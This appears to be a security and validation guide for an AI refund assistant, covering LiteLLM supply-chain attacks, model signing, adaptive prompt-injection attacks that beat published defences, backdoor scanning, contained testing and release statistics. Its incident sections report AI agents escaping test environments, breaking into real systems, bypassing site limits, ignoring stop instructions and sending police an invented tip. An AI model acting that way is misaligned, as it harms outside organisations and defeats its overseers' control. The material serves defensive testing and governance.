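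A tester checks these rules by submitting five bad downloads, each breaking one rule. The pipeline must refuse all five. The rules would not detect a backdoor in the weights themselves, which can be present in an otherwise safe file.

### Two attacks on one package

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to the compromised Trivy scanner, which exposed a token for publishing the package. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked both versions. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version automatically.

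LiteLLM named its shared build environment as a major contributing cause. If the scanner had run in its own environment, away from the publishing token, compromising the scanner would probably not have been enough to get the token. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments within a week.

A lock file would have protected users because it lists every package with its exact version and hash, and the installer rejects anything else. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* reproduces a notice in which LiteLLM reported that its official container image was unaffected because it used pinned versions. PyPI also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release.

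The refund company could combine the two: "The pipeline shall install only packages that match the approved lock file, and no release less than three days old shall enter that file." A tester gives the pipeline an altered package with an approved version number, then tries to add an hour-old release to the lock file. Both attempts must fail. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, with a named person approving each exception. The three-day wait works only because other people find the malware first. In March, a researcher reported the malware after it disrupted his computer.

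LiteLLM suffered a second attack on 21 October, despite its new pipeline. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to submit and approve a malicious release. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026), citing LiteLLM's first account of the incident, adds that they used one engineer's account to start the release, another's to approve it and a third's to delete the records. LiteLLM later said that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete, so the details may need correcting.

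The malicious release was on PyPI for under two hours, so a three-day wait would have protected users again. At LiteLLM, approval by a second account did not help because the attackers controlled both accounts. A stronger requirement would be: "Each approval shall require the approver to touch a physical security key." An attacker with only a stolen token could not do this. The refund company should apply the same rule to anyone who approves new weights.

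### Requirements for coding agents

LiteLLM initially believed the attackers had found the tokens in the logs of one of its own internal systems. It had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, include users' GitHub tokens in responses, which the system then logged. An agent that uses an engineer's login can leak it, giving an attacker all of the engineer's permissions, including permission to approve releases.

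AI agents now write much of the code at many companies, so the refund company needs requirements for them too.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Each agent shall have its own account and a named employee who answers for it | Tester picks 20 agent changes; each leads to one agent and one employee |
| An agent's credentials shall expire within an hour and allow it only to read one repository and propose changes there | Tester uses them to merge code, start a release and read tickets, weights and secrets; the system refuses every attempt |
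| Someone other than the employee who gave the agent its task shall review every change | The employee tries to approve the change; the system refuses |
| The system shall log every command that an agent runs, in a place the agent cannot alter, and remove secrets from the log | Tester has the agent print a fake key and then delete the log; the key does not appear and the log remains |

The agent should also run its code on a machine with no other secrets. In ThreatRoundup's case, a criminal's AI agent tested its credential-stealing code on its own machine, and the code published the agent's API key and database password. A legitimate agent could also leak its secrets if it installed a malicious package.

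Booth and colleagues assume that a team should check all code for vulnerabilities before using it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. This is sensible, because a missing permission check is equally dangerous in either case. However, checking AI-generated code can take more effort overall, because an agent can produce code much faster than people can read it.

Suppose the company's agents propose 40 changes a day, averaging 120 lines each. At 400 lines an hour, reading them properly takes 12 hours. If two developers can each spare three hours, they can read only half. They will be tempted to approve the rest after a glance, particularly if the code looks tidy and its tests pass. The company should limit the number of open agent changes to what its reviewers can handle, and give priority to code that affects login, refunds or the pipeline.

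Even careful reviewers miss faults that depend on code elsewhere. LiteLLM traced a customer's outage in September 2026 to a one-line change that passed data through an existing function. The function was correct for its original purpose, but the new data contained a reference back to itself, so memory use roughly doubled with each retry. The outage shows why even a short change that uses a familiar function needs testing under realistic conditions. LiteLLM did not attribute the line to an AI agent in its summary, and one case cannot show whether agents make more such errors than people do.

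To measure its own performance, the refund company labels each change as human-written or agent-written and counts the faults that later appear in each group. Every month, a tester also hides ten security faults in proposed changes in a test copy of the repository, and reviewers must find at least nine. This test is fairly lenient, because reviewers who usually catch only 70% of faults would still pass about 15% of the time. After several poor months, the company should reduce the amount of agent-written code.

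### Signing a model

Once the pipeline has built a model, the company needs to know that production runs exactly those files. The hash check in the first section covered only the weights. Model signing covers the whole bundle and also identifies who produced it:

1. The pipeline lists every file that affects the model's behaviour: the weights, the settings, the chat template, the system prompt and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.
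2. It computes a hash for each file.
3. It writes the names and hashes into one list, called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can create it.
4. The deployment service checks the signature before loading anything. The public key, like the approved hash, must be stored apart from the files it protects.
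5. The service recomputes every hash and compares it with the manifest. It refuses to start if a file has changed, is missing or does not appear in the list.

A tester should try a bundle with one changed byte, one with an extra file and one with a valid signature from the wrong key. The tester should also try last year's model, whose signature is still valid. To reject it, the service needs a list of currently approved releases as well as the public key.

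A signature proves where the files came from and that nobody has changed them since, but like a matching hash, it does not prove that they are harmless. LiteLLM says that in October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key. With keyless signing, the pipeline authenticates to a certificate service and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent key for an attacker to steal. This is an improvement, but it would not have stopped the October attack, because the attackers used the genuine pipeline.

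### The release record

Build provenance fills some of the gaps that a signature leaves. It is a statement, ideally signed by the build system, of which code and inputs went into a release and where the build took place. OpenSSF recommends extending two existing tools to AI: SLSA, a framework for protecting builds and recording their provenance, and Sigstore, which handles signing.

Checking provenance could have exposed the October attack. Help Net Security reports that the build record for LiteLLM's container image listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily have overlooked the hyphen, but a program that compared the names exactly would have rejected the image, even though LiteLLM's pipeline had produced it.

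A bill of materials lists every component of a release with its version. For an AI system, it should include models and datasets as well as packages. It is most useful when someone else announces a problem with a component. On 11 May 2026, researchers discovered a malicious version of mistralai, a package for using Mistral's models. LiteLLM could tell its customers that they were safe because its library did not use that package. A company without a bill of materials might spend days searching its machines to find out whether it used the package.

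The release record brings these documents together for one version of the model. A short version for the refund assistant might look like this:

| Entry | Refund assistant, release 2026-12 |
|---|---|
| Base model | Publisher, version 2.1, downloaded 3 November 2026; hash begins 9f2c |
| Training data | Snapshot of 30 November, 40,000 tickets; hash begins 41ab |
| Waivers | 1,200 tickets without collection dates; expires 31 January 2027 |
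| Code | Company repository, commit 7d03e1 |
| Bill of materials | 212 packages, one base model, one dataset |
| Build | Training environment, job 388, 2 December |
| Model bundle | Six files; manifest hash begins c85e |
| Known gaps | Base model's training data undisclosed |
| Pipeline signature | Valid, 2 December |
| Test report | Not yet received |
| Validator's decision and signature | Pending |

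The "known gaps" entry follows Booth and colleagues, who accept that teams cannot track every part of a model's training and advise them to document what their secure practices do not cover. Without this entry, a reader might mistake a missing detail for a clerical error or assume that someone had checked it.

The record should be in storage where the pipeline can add entries but nobody can change old ones. If a tester finds a mistake, the correction becomes a new entry with its own date and author. The deployment service checks the record before it loads the bundle and blocks release 2026-12 until the last two rows are complete.

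## Requirements for testers

Release 2026-12 of the refund assistant cannot go live until its record contains a test report. Under ETSI provision 5.2.5-1, the company, as Developer, must ensure that every model or system it releases has been tested as part of a security assessment. As System Operator, it must also test before deployment, with the Developer's support (5.2.5-2). ETSI only recommends most of the measures that make the results credible, including using independent testers with relevant skills (5.2.5-2.1), sharing findings with operators (5.2.5-3), and checking outputs for leaks and unintended influence (5.2.5-4 and 5.2.5-4.1). The company would do well to treat these recommendations as requirements.

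Provision 5.2.3-3 also requires the company to re-run evaluations on any released model that it intends to use. The publisher's scores come from prompts and settings that differ from the company's. The company should test the base model as downloaded and again after fine-tuning. Suppose the base model ignores injected instructions in 97% of the test emails and the fine-tuned model does so in only 91%. The fine-tuning probably caused the drop, so the developer can start by examining it. Booth and colleagues recommend in practice PW.8 that a team retest whenever it retrains a model or adds a data source, which for the refund assistant means every month.

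### Independence and skill

A requirement for independence could be: "No tester shall have written code, labelled tickets or chosen training settings for the release under test, or report to anyone who did." The validator checks compliance by comparing the names in the test report with those in the change logs. A company with four technical staff may have to hire an outside firm to meet the requirement.

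The people who designed a defence are often best placed to find its weaknesses because they know the system better than outsiders do. Developers should therefore attack their own work first and give their notes to the testers, but the developers' failed attacks should not count towards a pass.

ETSI asks for testers with skills relevant to AI systems because an expert in testing login pages may not think to hide an instruction in a delivery note. The company can check a candidate's skills by having a developer plant five flaws in a copy of the assistant, including one in the order record and one in the training tickets, and giving the candidate two days to find at least four.

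When a company hires outside testers, each side may also assume that the other has secured the test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left an environment connected to the internet. The contract should name one person to confirm that the environment is isolated.

### Scope

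For each threat in the threat model, testers either run a test or record why they did not. They may attack only the systems listed in the test scope, which excludes the payment provider and the courier's website. Booth and colleagues name six kinds of test that suit AI models.

| Kind of test | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Unit test | The program rejects an order number that is not on the customer's list |
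| Integration test | A valid claim on the website leads to one payment of the right amount |
| Use case test | Fifty ordinary complaints each receive the right link |
| Penetration test | A tester tries to log in as another customer |
| Red teaming | A team plays the fraud group for a week, using any method in scope |
| Adversarial test | Testers rewrite an email until the model returns the reason code they want |

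### Keeping test data out of training

A model trained on the test emails can pass the test without being secure. Requirement 7 in the traceability table stops developers from opening the release test emails, and ETSI's provision 5.2.1-4 makes protecting test data mandatory. But the emails can still leak into the training data in less obvious ways. If testers send them through the live mailbox, the monthly log export adds them to the next dataset. A developer may also add a successful attack to the training data as a fix after a tester pastes it into a bug report. The model then resists that email, so passing the test no longer shows that the model is secure.

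The company could require that no training ticket share ten consecutive words with a release test email, apart from standard phrases. The training script compares hashes of the word sequences, so developers never see the emails. To check the script, a tester adds three test emails, one lightly reworded, to a copy of the dataset, and the script must reject all three. In bug reports, testers should give one example of each successful attack and withhold several similar ones.

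The test set still becomes less reliable over time, because developers keep whichever changes improve the results on it. Replacing 75 of the 300 injection emails each month would take about six hours, at five minutes per email. Public test sets have another weakness, because the web data originally used to train the base model may have included them.

### Runs that someone else can repeat

Each run's log should contain the model bundle's manifest hash, the hash of the test set, the settings, the version of the test software and every input and output. A second tester then reruns 30 randomly chosen emails, and at least 28 results must match the log. A perfect match may be impossible because a language model's output is usually partly random. For the same reason, one attempt per email is not enough. If an injection works one time in ten, a single attempt will miss it 90% of the time, and ten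 attempts will miss it 35% of the time.

Testers must report failures as well as passes. Suppose a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing a test. A team that runs the test five times and reports only the best result has a 67% chance of showing a pass. The test system should therefore number every run before it starts, and the report should account for every run, including abandoned ones. The report should also list untested threats. Testers send the findings to the validator and the staff who run the service. If the company sold the assistant to other shops, those shops would also receive the findings.

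### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

The fixed list of 300 injection emails is useful for checking whether a new version has become worse, but a developer can make a model resist known attacks without making it resist new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this difference can be. Its team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

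The team used four methods, each of which repeatedly proposed attacks, scored them against the defended model and improved the most promising ones. In the search method, a language model rewrote the best attacks so far. In reinforcement learning, the attacking model was rewarded for attacks that scored well. Gradient methods used the target's weights to calculate which changes to the text should help, though the researchers found these methods unreliable. The fourth method was a competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

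| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
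| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time on a dummy task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

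Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against the first pair and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attacks often succeeded by avoiding what the defence checked for. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task to the model, so one attack presented the harmful action as a necessary first step in that task. MELON checks for actions that occur in both runs, so an attacker who knew this used an injection that took effect only in the first run.

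These rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and chose the attack most likely to beat each one. They also tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models resist injections better. But the main finding does not depend on the exact rates. A defence with a 1% attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks could have a 95% rate against an attacker who adapted. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking careless attackers, as one of several layers of defence.

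### A minimum standard for an adaptive test

Since the redesign, the assistant's model has had no way to pay anyone, so the original goal of requirement 3 is no longer achievable and the testers need new ones. They succeed if the dummy account makes a payment that the company's records do not support, or if a reply contains another customer's details. Either result blocks the release. They also record any email that makes the model return a reason code they chose in advance. This result is less serious because the code leads only to an unhelpful link.

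The experiments by Nasr and colleagues support eight conditions for such a test:

1. The testers receive the full design, including the system prompt and every defence.
2. They see the result of each attempt and can revise the attack.
3. They use at least one automated method and at least one skilled person. On a selected group of tasks and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, taken together, beat every one.
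4. They attack the complete system as well as each defence separately.
5. The budget at least equals that of the strongest outside attacker in the threat model.
6. A program judges success from records such as the payment log, and a person reads every apparent success. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can also fool models used as graders.
7. After each fix, the testers attack again with a new budget, because blocking the successful email only adds it to a fixed list.
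8. The report gives the money and hours spent before the first success, or states that there was no success within the budget.

The refund company's threat model assumes the fraud group has a budget of several thousand euros. Suppose the company takes this to mean 5,000. At two cents per attempt, 2,000 euros buys 100,000 automated attempts, and the other 3,000 pays for 40 hours of a skilled tester's work at 75 euros an hour. The testers work on a copy of the service without the live version's email limits, since an attacker could rehearse privately on the public base model.

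The eighth condition requires testers to report how much effort it takes to find a successful attack, because the average success rate would be misleading. One success in 100,000 attempts is a rate of 0.001%, but the attacker can then send the successful email repeatedly.

A tester's budget limits what passing a test can prove. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, and argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. The refund company can claim only that its system withstood 5,000 euros' worth of attack, and the same sum will buy a stronger attack next year. The script that tries all 30 valid answers gives a firmer result for the part of the system it covers, because no valid answer is left untested for a later attacker to exploit.

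### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

An adaptive test can run for weeks without finding a backdoor, because the backdoor stays inactive until someone supplies the trigger. Booth and colleagues give high priority to scanning all models for backdoors. Scanning the file format does not detect them, so testers have to examine the model's behavior or internals.

The simplest method is to try suspicious phrases. The refund company has an advantage because it holds all the tickets used in fine-tuning. A script lists every phrase of two to five words that appears in at least 20 tickets. That threshold is well below the 50 to 90 planted examples with which Souly and colleagues' attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded more than 80% of the time. The script then adds each phrase to ten emails with known reason codes, so 30,000 phrases would take 300,000 runs. If adding a phrase changes the model's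 answer to the same wrong code in eight of the ten emails, a tester reads the tickets that contain it. Many of these phrases will be innocent, because some, such as "arrived smashed", should change the answer.

This method misses triggers that depend on a topic, a date or two phrases together. It also reveals little about the base model, whose training data the company has never seen. There are a trillion possible three-word triggers in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30 years.

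With access to the weights, testers can use a program to search for text that pushes the model towards one answer when added to many unrelated emails. Finding such text does not prove that the model has a backdoor, because some odd strings have the same effect on clean models. Testers can also compare the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, with those of a trusted model. Fine-tuning changes many of these numbers for reasons unrelated to backdoors, so testers need examples of known backdoors to tell which differences matter.

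A clean result from any of these methods is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Even a tester who guesses the trigger may not see the backdoor activate. The weakest backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted seldom worked when the trigger was present. Nasr and colleagues also list backdoor defences among the protections that adaptive attackers had defeated in earlier research.

A clean scan is weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor if the attacker prepared for the scan. Suppose that 2% of models from similar publishers contain a backdoor and that the scan finds 80% of backdoors. Leaving false alarms aside, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 2% to 0.4%. If the attacker practised against the same scanner until it found only 5% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance only to 1.9%.

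The company can measure how well its backdoor scan works. A developer fine-tunes ten copies of the model, plants a different backdoor in six of them and does not tell the tester which. The tester must find at least five of the six and raise no more than one false alarm. The report then gives the detection rate next to the scan result, with a note that the rate applies only to backdoors that the company thought of planting.

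### When the test itself does damage

The refund assistant's model has no tools, but an AI agent that plays the attacker needs several. The agent might probe the login page, write programs and send thousands of requests. If the test environment has an open connection to outside networks, the agent can do the same to other people's systems.

Two companies disclosed such incidents in July 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one partner's environments were connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Claude models gained unauthorised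 access to real systems in four incidents.

Fortune (2026) gives details of two incidents. In one, 15 real systems installed a package from Claude during the hour or so it was online. One of these systems was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude obtained and used that company's credentials. In the other, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the system was not part of the exercise. Models may therefore behave differently when they think they are in a test, which is another reason to be careful with good test results.

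None of the organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic's own records were also hard to search. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January incident because it left out some runs with internet access. A second scan, of about 481 million transcripts, found no further cases as serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less severe cases in ordinary evaluations and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each government agency involved.

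Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* shows that some of the incidents had ordinary causes. A research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of another form but submitted it several times, expecting one more confirmation page. The same model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September.

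Anthropic has since restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases and they stopped every one. This is encouraging, but those cases are another fixed list, and the tools also need to block actions that nobody has reported yet.

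### Requirements for containing a test

The refund company can turn these incidents into requirements, several of which follow the practices Anthropic introduced in August for partners who test its models with reduced safeguards.

| Subject | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | The test environment shall connect to nothing outside except the attacking model's interface, and a script shall confirm this before every run | Tester opens another connection in a copy; the script refuses to start the run |
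| Credentials | The environment shall contain no key or password that works elsewhere; a gateway outside it shall hold the attacking model's key | Tester tries every credential that the agent can read on live systems; all fail |
| Live monitoring | A monitor that has the written scope shall check each action before it runs and block any that breaks the scope | A script attempts 20 forbidden actions, ten of them unknown to whoever built the monitor; it blocks all 20 |
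| Stopping a run | A blocked action shall end the run, cut the machine's network connection and alert the tester on duty | The same script runs at an unannounced time; the run ends within five seconds and the tester responds within ten minutes |
| Working tasks | A person or script shall complete each task before an agent attempts it | Validator picks five tasks and repeats the recorded solutions |
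| Review | A program shall search every transcript for outside addresses, and a tester shall read those it flags within one working day | Developer hides an outside address in one transcript; the tester reports it the next day |

The network rule matters most because a firewall applies regardless of what an agent intends. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration and needed several layers of protection. It recommends both checking the configuration and instructing the model to look for a way out before the evaluation begins, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. If the model finds a way out, it must stop and report it.

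The fifth requirement affects security as well as convenience. Agents that cannot finish a task as intended often look for other routes, some of which lead outside the scope. This happened in the October report when the practice form failed to load.

The prompt should set the scope through instructions such as "Do not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open. The statement "You have no internet access" would then be false, and a model that had read it might treat real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic suspects that this contributed to the July incidents. The prompt should also list permitted actions rather than every prohibited one, because the Philadelphia instructions failed on an action that nobody had listed.

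Live monitoring creates extra work. If the monitor wrongly stops one attempt in 1,000, a test of 100,000 attempts will produce 100 false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes a tester more than eight hours, and the tester will be tempted to loosen the monitor's rules. A second person should therefore have to approve any change to the rules during a test.

If an agent reaches someone else's system, the tester on duty stops all similar runs, revokes every credential the agent could have used and saves the logs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began reviewing transcripts. The refund company should also set a deadline for telling the affected organisation, for example 24 hours after discovery, and keep an up-to-date list of whom to call.

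### Does a research exemption cover such tests?

The July incidents have also led to a legal dispute. On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, announced that its AI Office had requested information from providers of advanced models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among these providers and had already supplied documents that the office considered insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

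Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A fine could reach 3% of yearly sales.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act did not apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers conclude the Act covers only models already on sale. This reading has practical merit because laboratories need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they might test less if every failed test could lead to a fine.

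A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agrees that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they begin to apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources argue that the incidents could also amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that wording seems to describe planned trials, so it may not fit an accidental escape.

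The Commission's position is easier to defend as policy than as a reading of the text. An agent's status as research doesn't help the people whose systems it breaks into, but the exclusion has no clear exception for accidents. The courts may have to settle the question.

The refund company should not rely on the exemption, because its assistant is already in service and the exemption applies only to the AI Act. If one of its test agents broke into the courier's website and copied customers' addresses, the company could still be liable under data protection and computer crime law.

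## Deciding whether a model may be released

The test report on release 2026-12 fills one of the two empty rows in the release record. The last row is for the validator's decision. Good test results alone do not determine that decision, because a model can pass every test and still be unsuitable for its intended use.

Validation is the judgement, based on evidence, that a model is fit for its stated use and that its limits are known. It differs from verification, in which a team checks whether it built what it specified, and from security testing, in which testers try to break the result. Suppose the refund assistant sends every customer the correct link, and no tester can extract a payment or another customer's details. The assistant has passed verification and security testing, but if a third of customers give up at the login page because they have forgotten their passwords, it is unfit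 for handling refund requests. A validator would discover this by asking what customers did after they received the link.

### The order of work

1. Fix the acceptance criteria. On 20 November, before the training snapshot exists, the designer, the tester and the head of finance write down the pass marks, and the validator signs them.
2. Collect the evidence. The testers finish their report on 9 December, a week after the build.
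3. Have someone challenge it. The validator, an analyst in the finance department who built none of the system, looks for ways in which the evidence could mislead and can order more tests.
4. Decide. The validator can approve the release, approve it with conditions or refuse it.
5. Record the limits and conditions, so that the staff who run the service know what the approval does not cover.

### How banks validate models

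Banks have the most developed practice of this kind. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would move together under stress, and too few independent people had challenged those models.

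On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts, which also suit the refund assistant.

| Part | What the validator examines | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The design, assumptions, choice of data and developers' own tests | Are six reason codes enough to describe what customers ask for? |
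| Outcomes analysis | The model's outputs against what later happened | Does the order that the model picked match the one the customer claimed for after logging in? |
| Ongoing monitoring | Whether the model still works as products, customers and conditions change | Does the match get worse after the company starts selling furniture? |

In this example, outcomes analysis misses customers who received a useless link and gave up, because they never made a claim, so staff have to read a sample of those emails.

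SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to have the faults corrected. Standing is easy to overlook. If a launch manager can overrule the refund company's validator, the validator's findings are only advisory. An organisation can check for effective challenge by reading its last twelve release decisions and counting how many led to an extra test, a condition or a refusal. A count of zero means that either the developers' work was exceptionally good or nobody is challenging it.

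The guidance sets no enforceable standard, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of model risk.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so it would not cover the refund assistant's language model even if a large bank ran it. The agencies leave each bank to choose controls through its own risk management, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a planned request for information on how banks use such systems. American Banker accepts that rules written for statistical models fit language models badly. However, it objects that the agencies removed those rules without a replacement, while examiners will still ask each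 bank how it tests its AI.

### The OCC's framework for generative AI

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. It suggests that controls, including the independence of validation, could increase with the consequences of failure, however simple the technology (OCC, 2026). A basic agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the framework puts payment bots that act on their own in the highest of four risk levels. The original refund assistant would have been in that level, but the redesigned one probably would not, because ordinary software now decides whether to pay.

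The OCC's supervisory framework for AI is a resource for examiners and creates no new duties for banks. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that, according to the framework, the traditional approach of validating a system at one point in time may not be enough if its outputs vary or a supplier can change the model. An approval should therefore name the exact version it covers and have an end date.

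### Should validators be formally separate?

Apart from the risk of developers approving their own work, the main argument for a separate validation team is that people who built a model want it released. The Federal Reserve recognises that development and validation groups can have conflicting incentives. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) similarly argues for independent evaluation because better statistics cannot remove a conflict of interest.

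However, having a separate team does not guarantee a good review. According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. American Banker's examples support this view, since Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit. A separate team may also know too little about the model to ask difficult questions, and a small company may not be able to afford one.

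Separation is still useful because outsiders can check it in minutes, whereas judging rigour takes expertise and time. If a company cannot maintain a separate department, a reasonable compromise is to have the release signed off by someone who did not build the model and does not stand to gain from its launch. That person may ask the developers to explain the model. The refund company's analyst meets this standard, and the company can hire a specialist for two days to assess the more technical evidence, such as the backdoor scan. A bank whose model moves millions without human review should pay for a full team.

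### Acceptance criteria that can mislead

Suppose the company requires that fewer than 1% of refund requests get lost, meaning that the customer receives no reply and the email never reaches staff. Testers then find four lost requests in 628. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, so someone will suggest raising the limit to 1.5% to let the model pass. Kaur recommends registering the target rates, sampling method and decision rules before testing. The company can enforce this by setting the test system to run only after it has received the signed criteria, and to report any later changes to them.

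Criteria can also omit serious harms. If the company counted only wrongful payments, an assistant that deleted every email would pass. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* points to false statements about fees, interest rates and account status, which a security team might easily leave out. The validator should compare the criteria with the threat model and recent customer complaints, and ask for a written reason wherever a serious harm has no criterion.

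A good average can hide poor results for one group of customers. If 8% of emails are in Polish, the model could get one in five of them wrong and still look good overall. Each important group therefore needs its own pass mark and enough tests for the result to be meaningful. With only ten Polish emails, a model that is right 80% of the time would get at least nine right in 38% of test runs. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about monitoring, which may need to cover rare events that cause material harm as well as average performance.

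### How many tests a pass mark needs

Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that it loses fewer than 1% of refund requests. The calculation is the one used earlier for a one-in-a-thousand fault, now with a true rate of 1%. The chance that all *n* randomly chosen requests get through must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 tests with no failures. If the true failure rate were above 1%, that result would be even less likely, so 299 tests are enough for higher rates too.

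The company can also allow one or two failures if it runs more tests. It assumes a true failure rate of 1%, adds up the probabilities of every result it would accept, and finds the smallest *n* for which the total is 5% or less.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

A model that fails once in 500 requests is well within the 1% limit, yet it would fail the shortest test almost half the time. The longer tests reject fewer good models, so they can be worth the extra work.

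The company must choose one row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans 299 tests, but extends the run to 473 after one failure and to 628 after a second. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

The 95% figure is a choice, and Kaur shows how to derive a standard from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the validator starts out considering safe and unsafe equally likely, the evidence must shift the odds towards safe by a factor of 100. If a safe model fails 0.5% of the time and an unsafe one 1%, that takes 915 tests with no failures. A run of 299 tests with no failures shifts the odds by a factor of only about 4.5.

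### What counts as one test

These figures assume that the tests are independent. Three hundred emails written as ten variations on each of 30 templates contain less information than 300 unrelated emails, because a model that handles one variation will probably handle the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 emails count as about 158 independent ones. A clean result then supports a limit of about 1.9% rather than 1%, though the correction is approximate.

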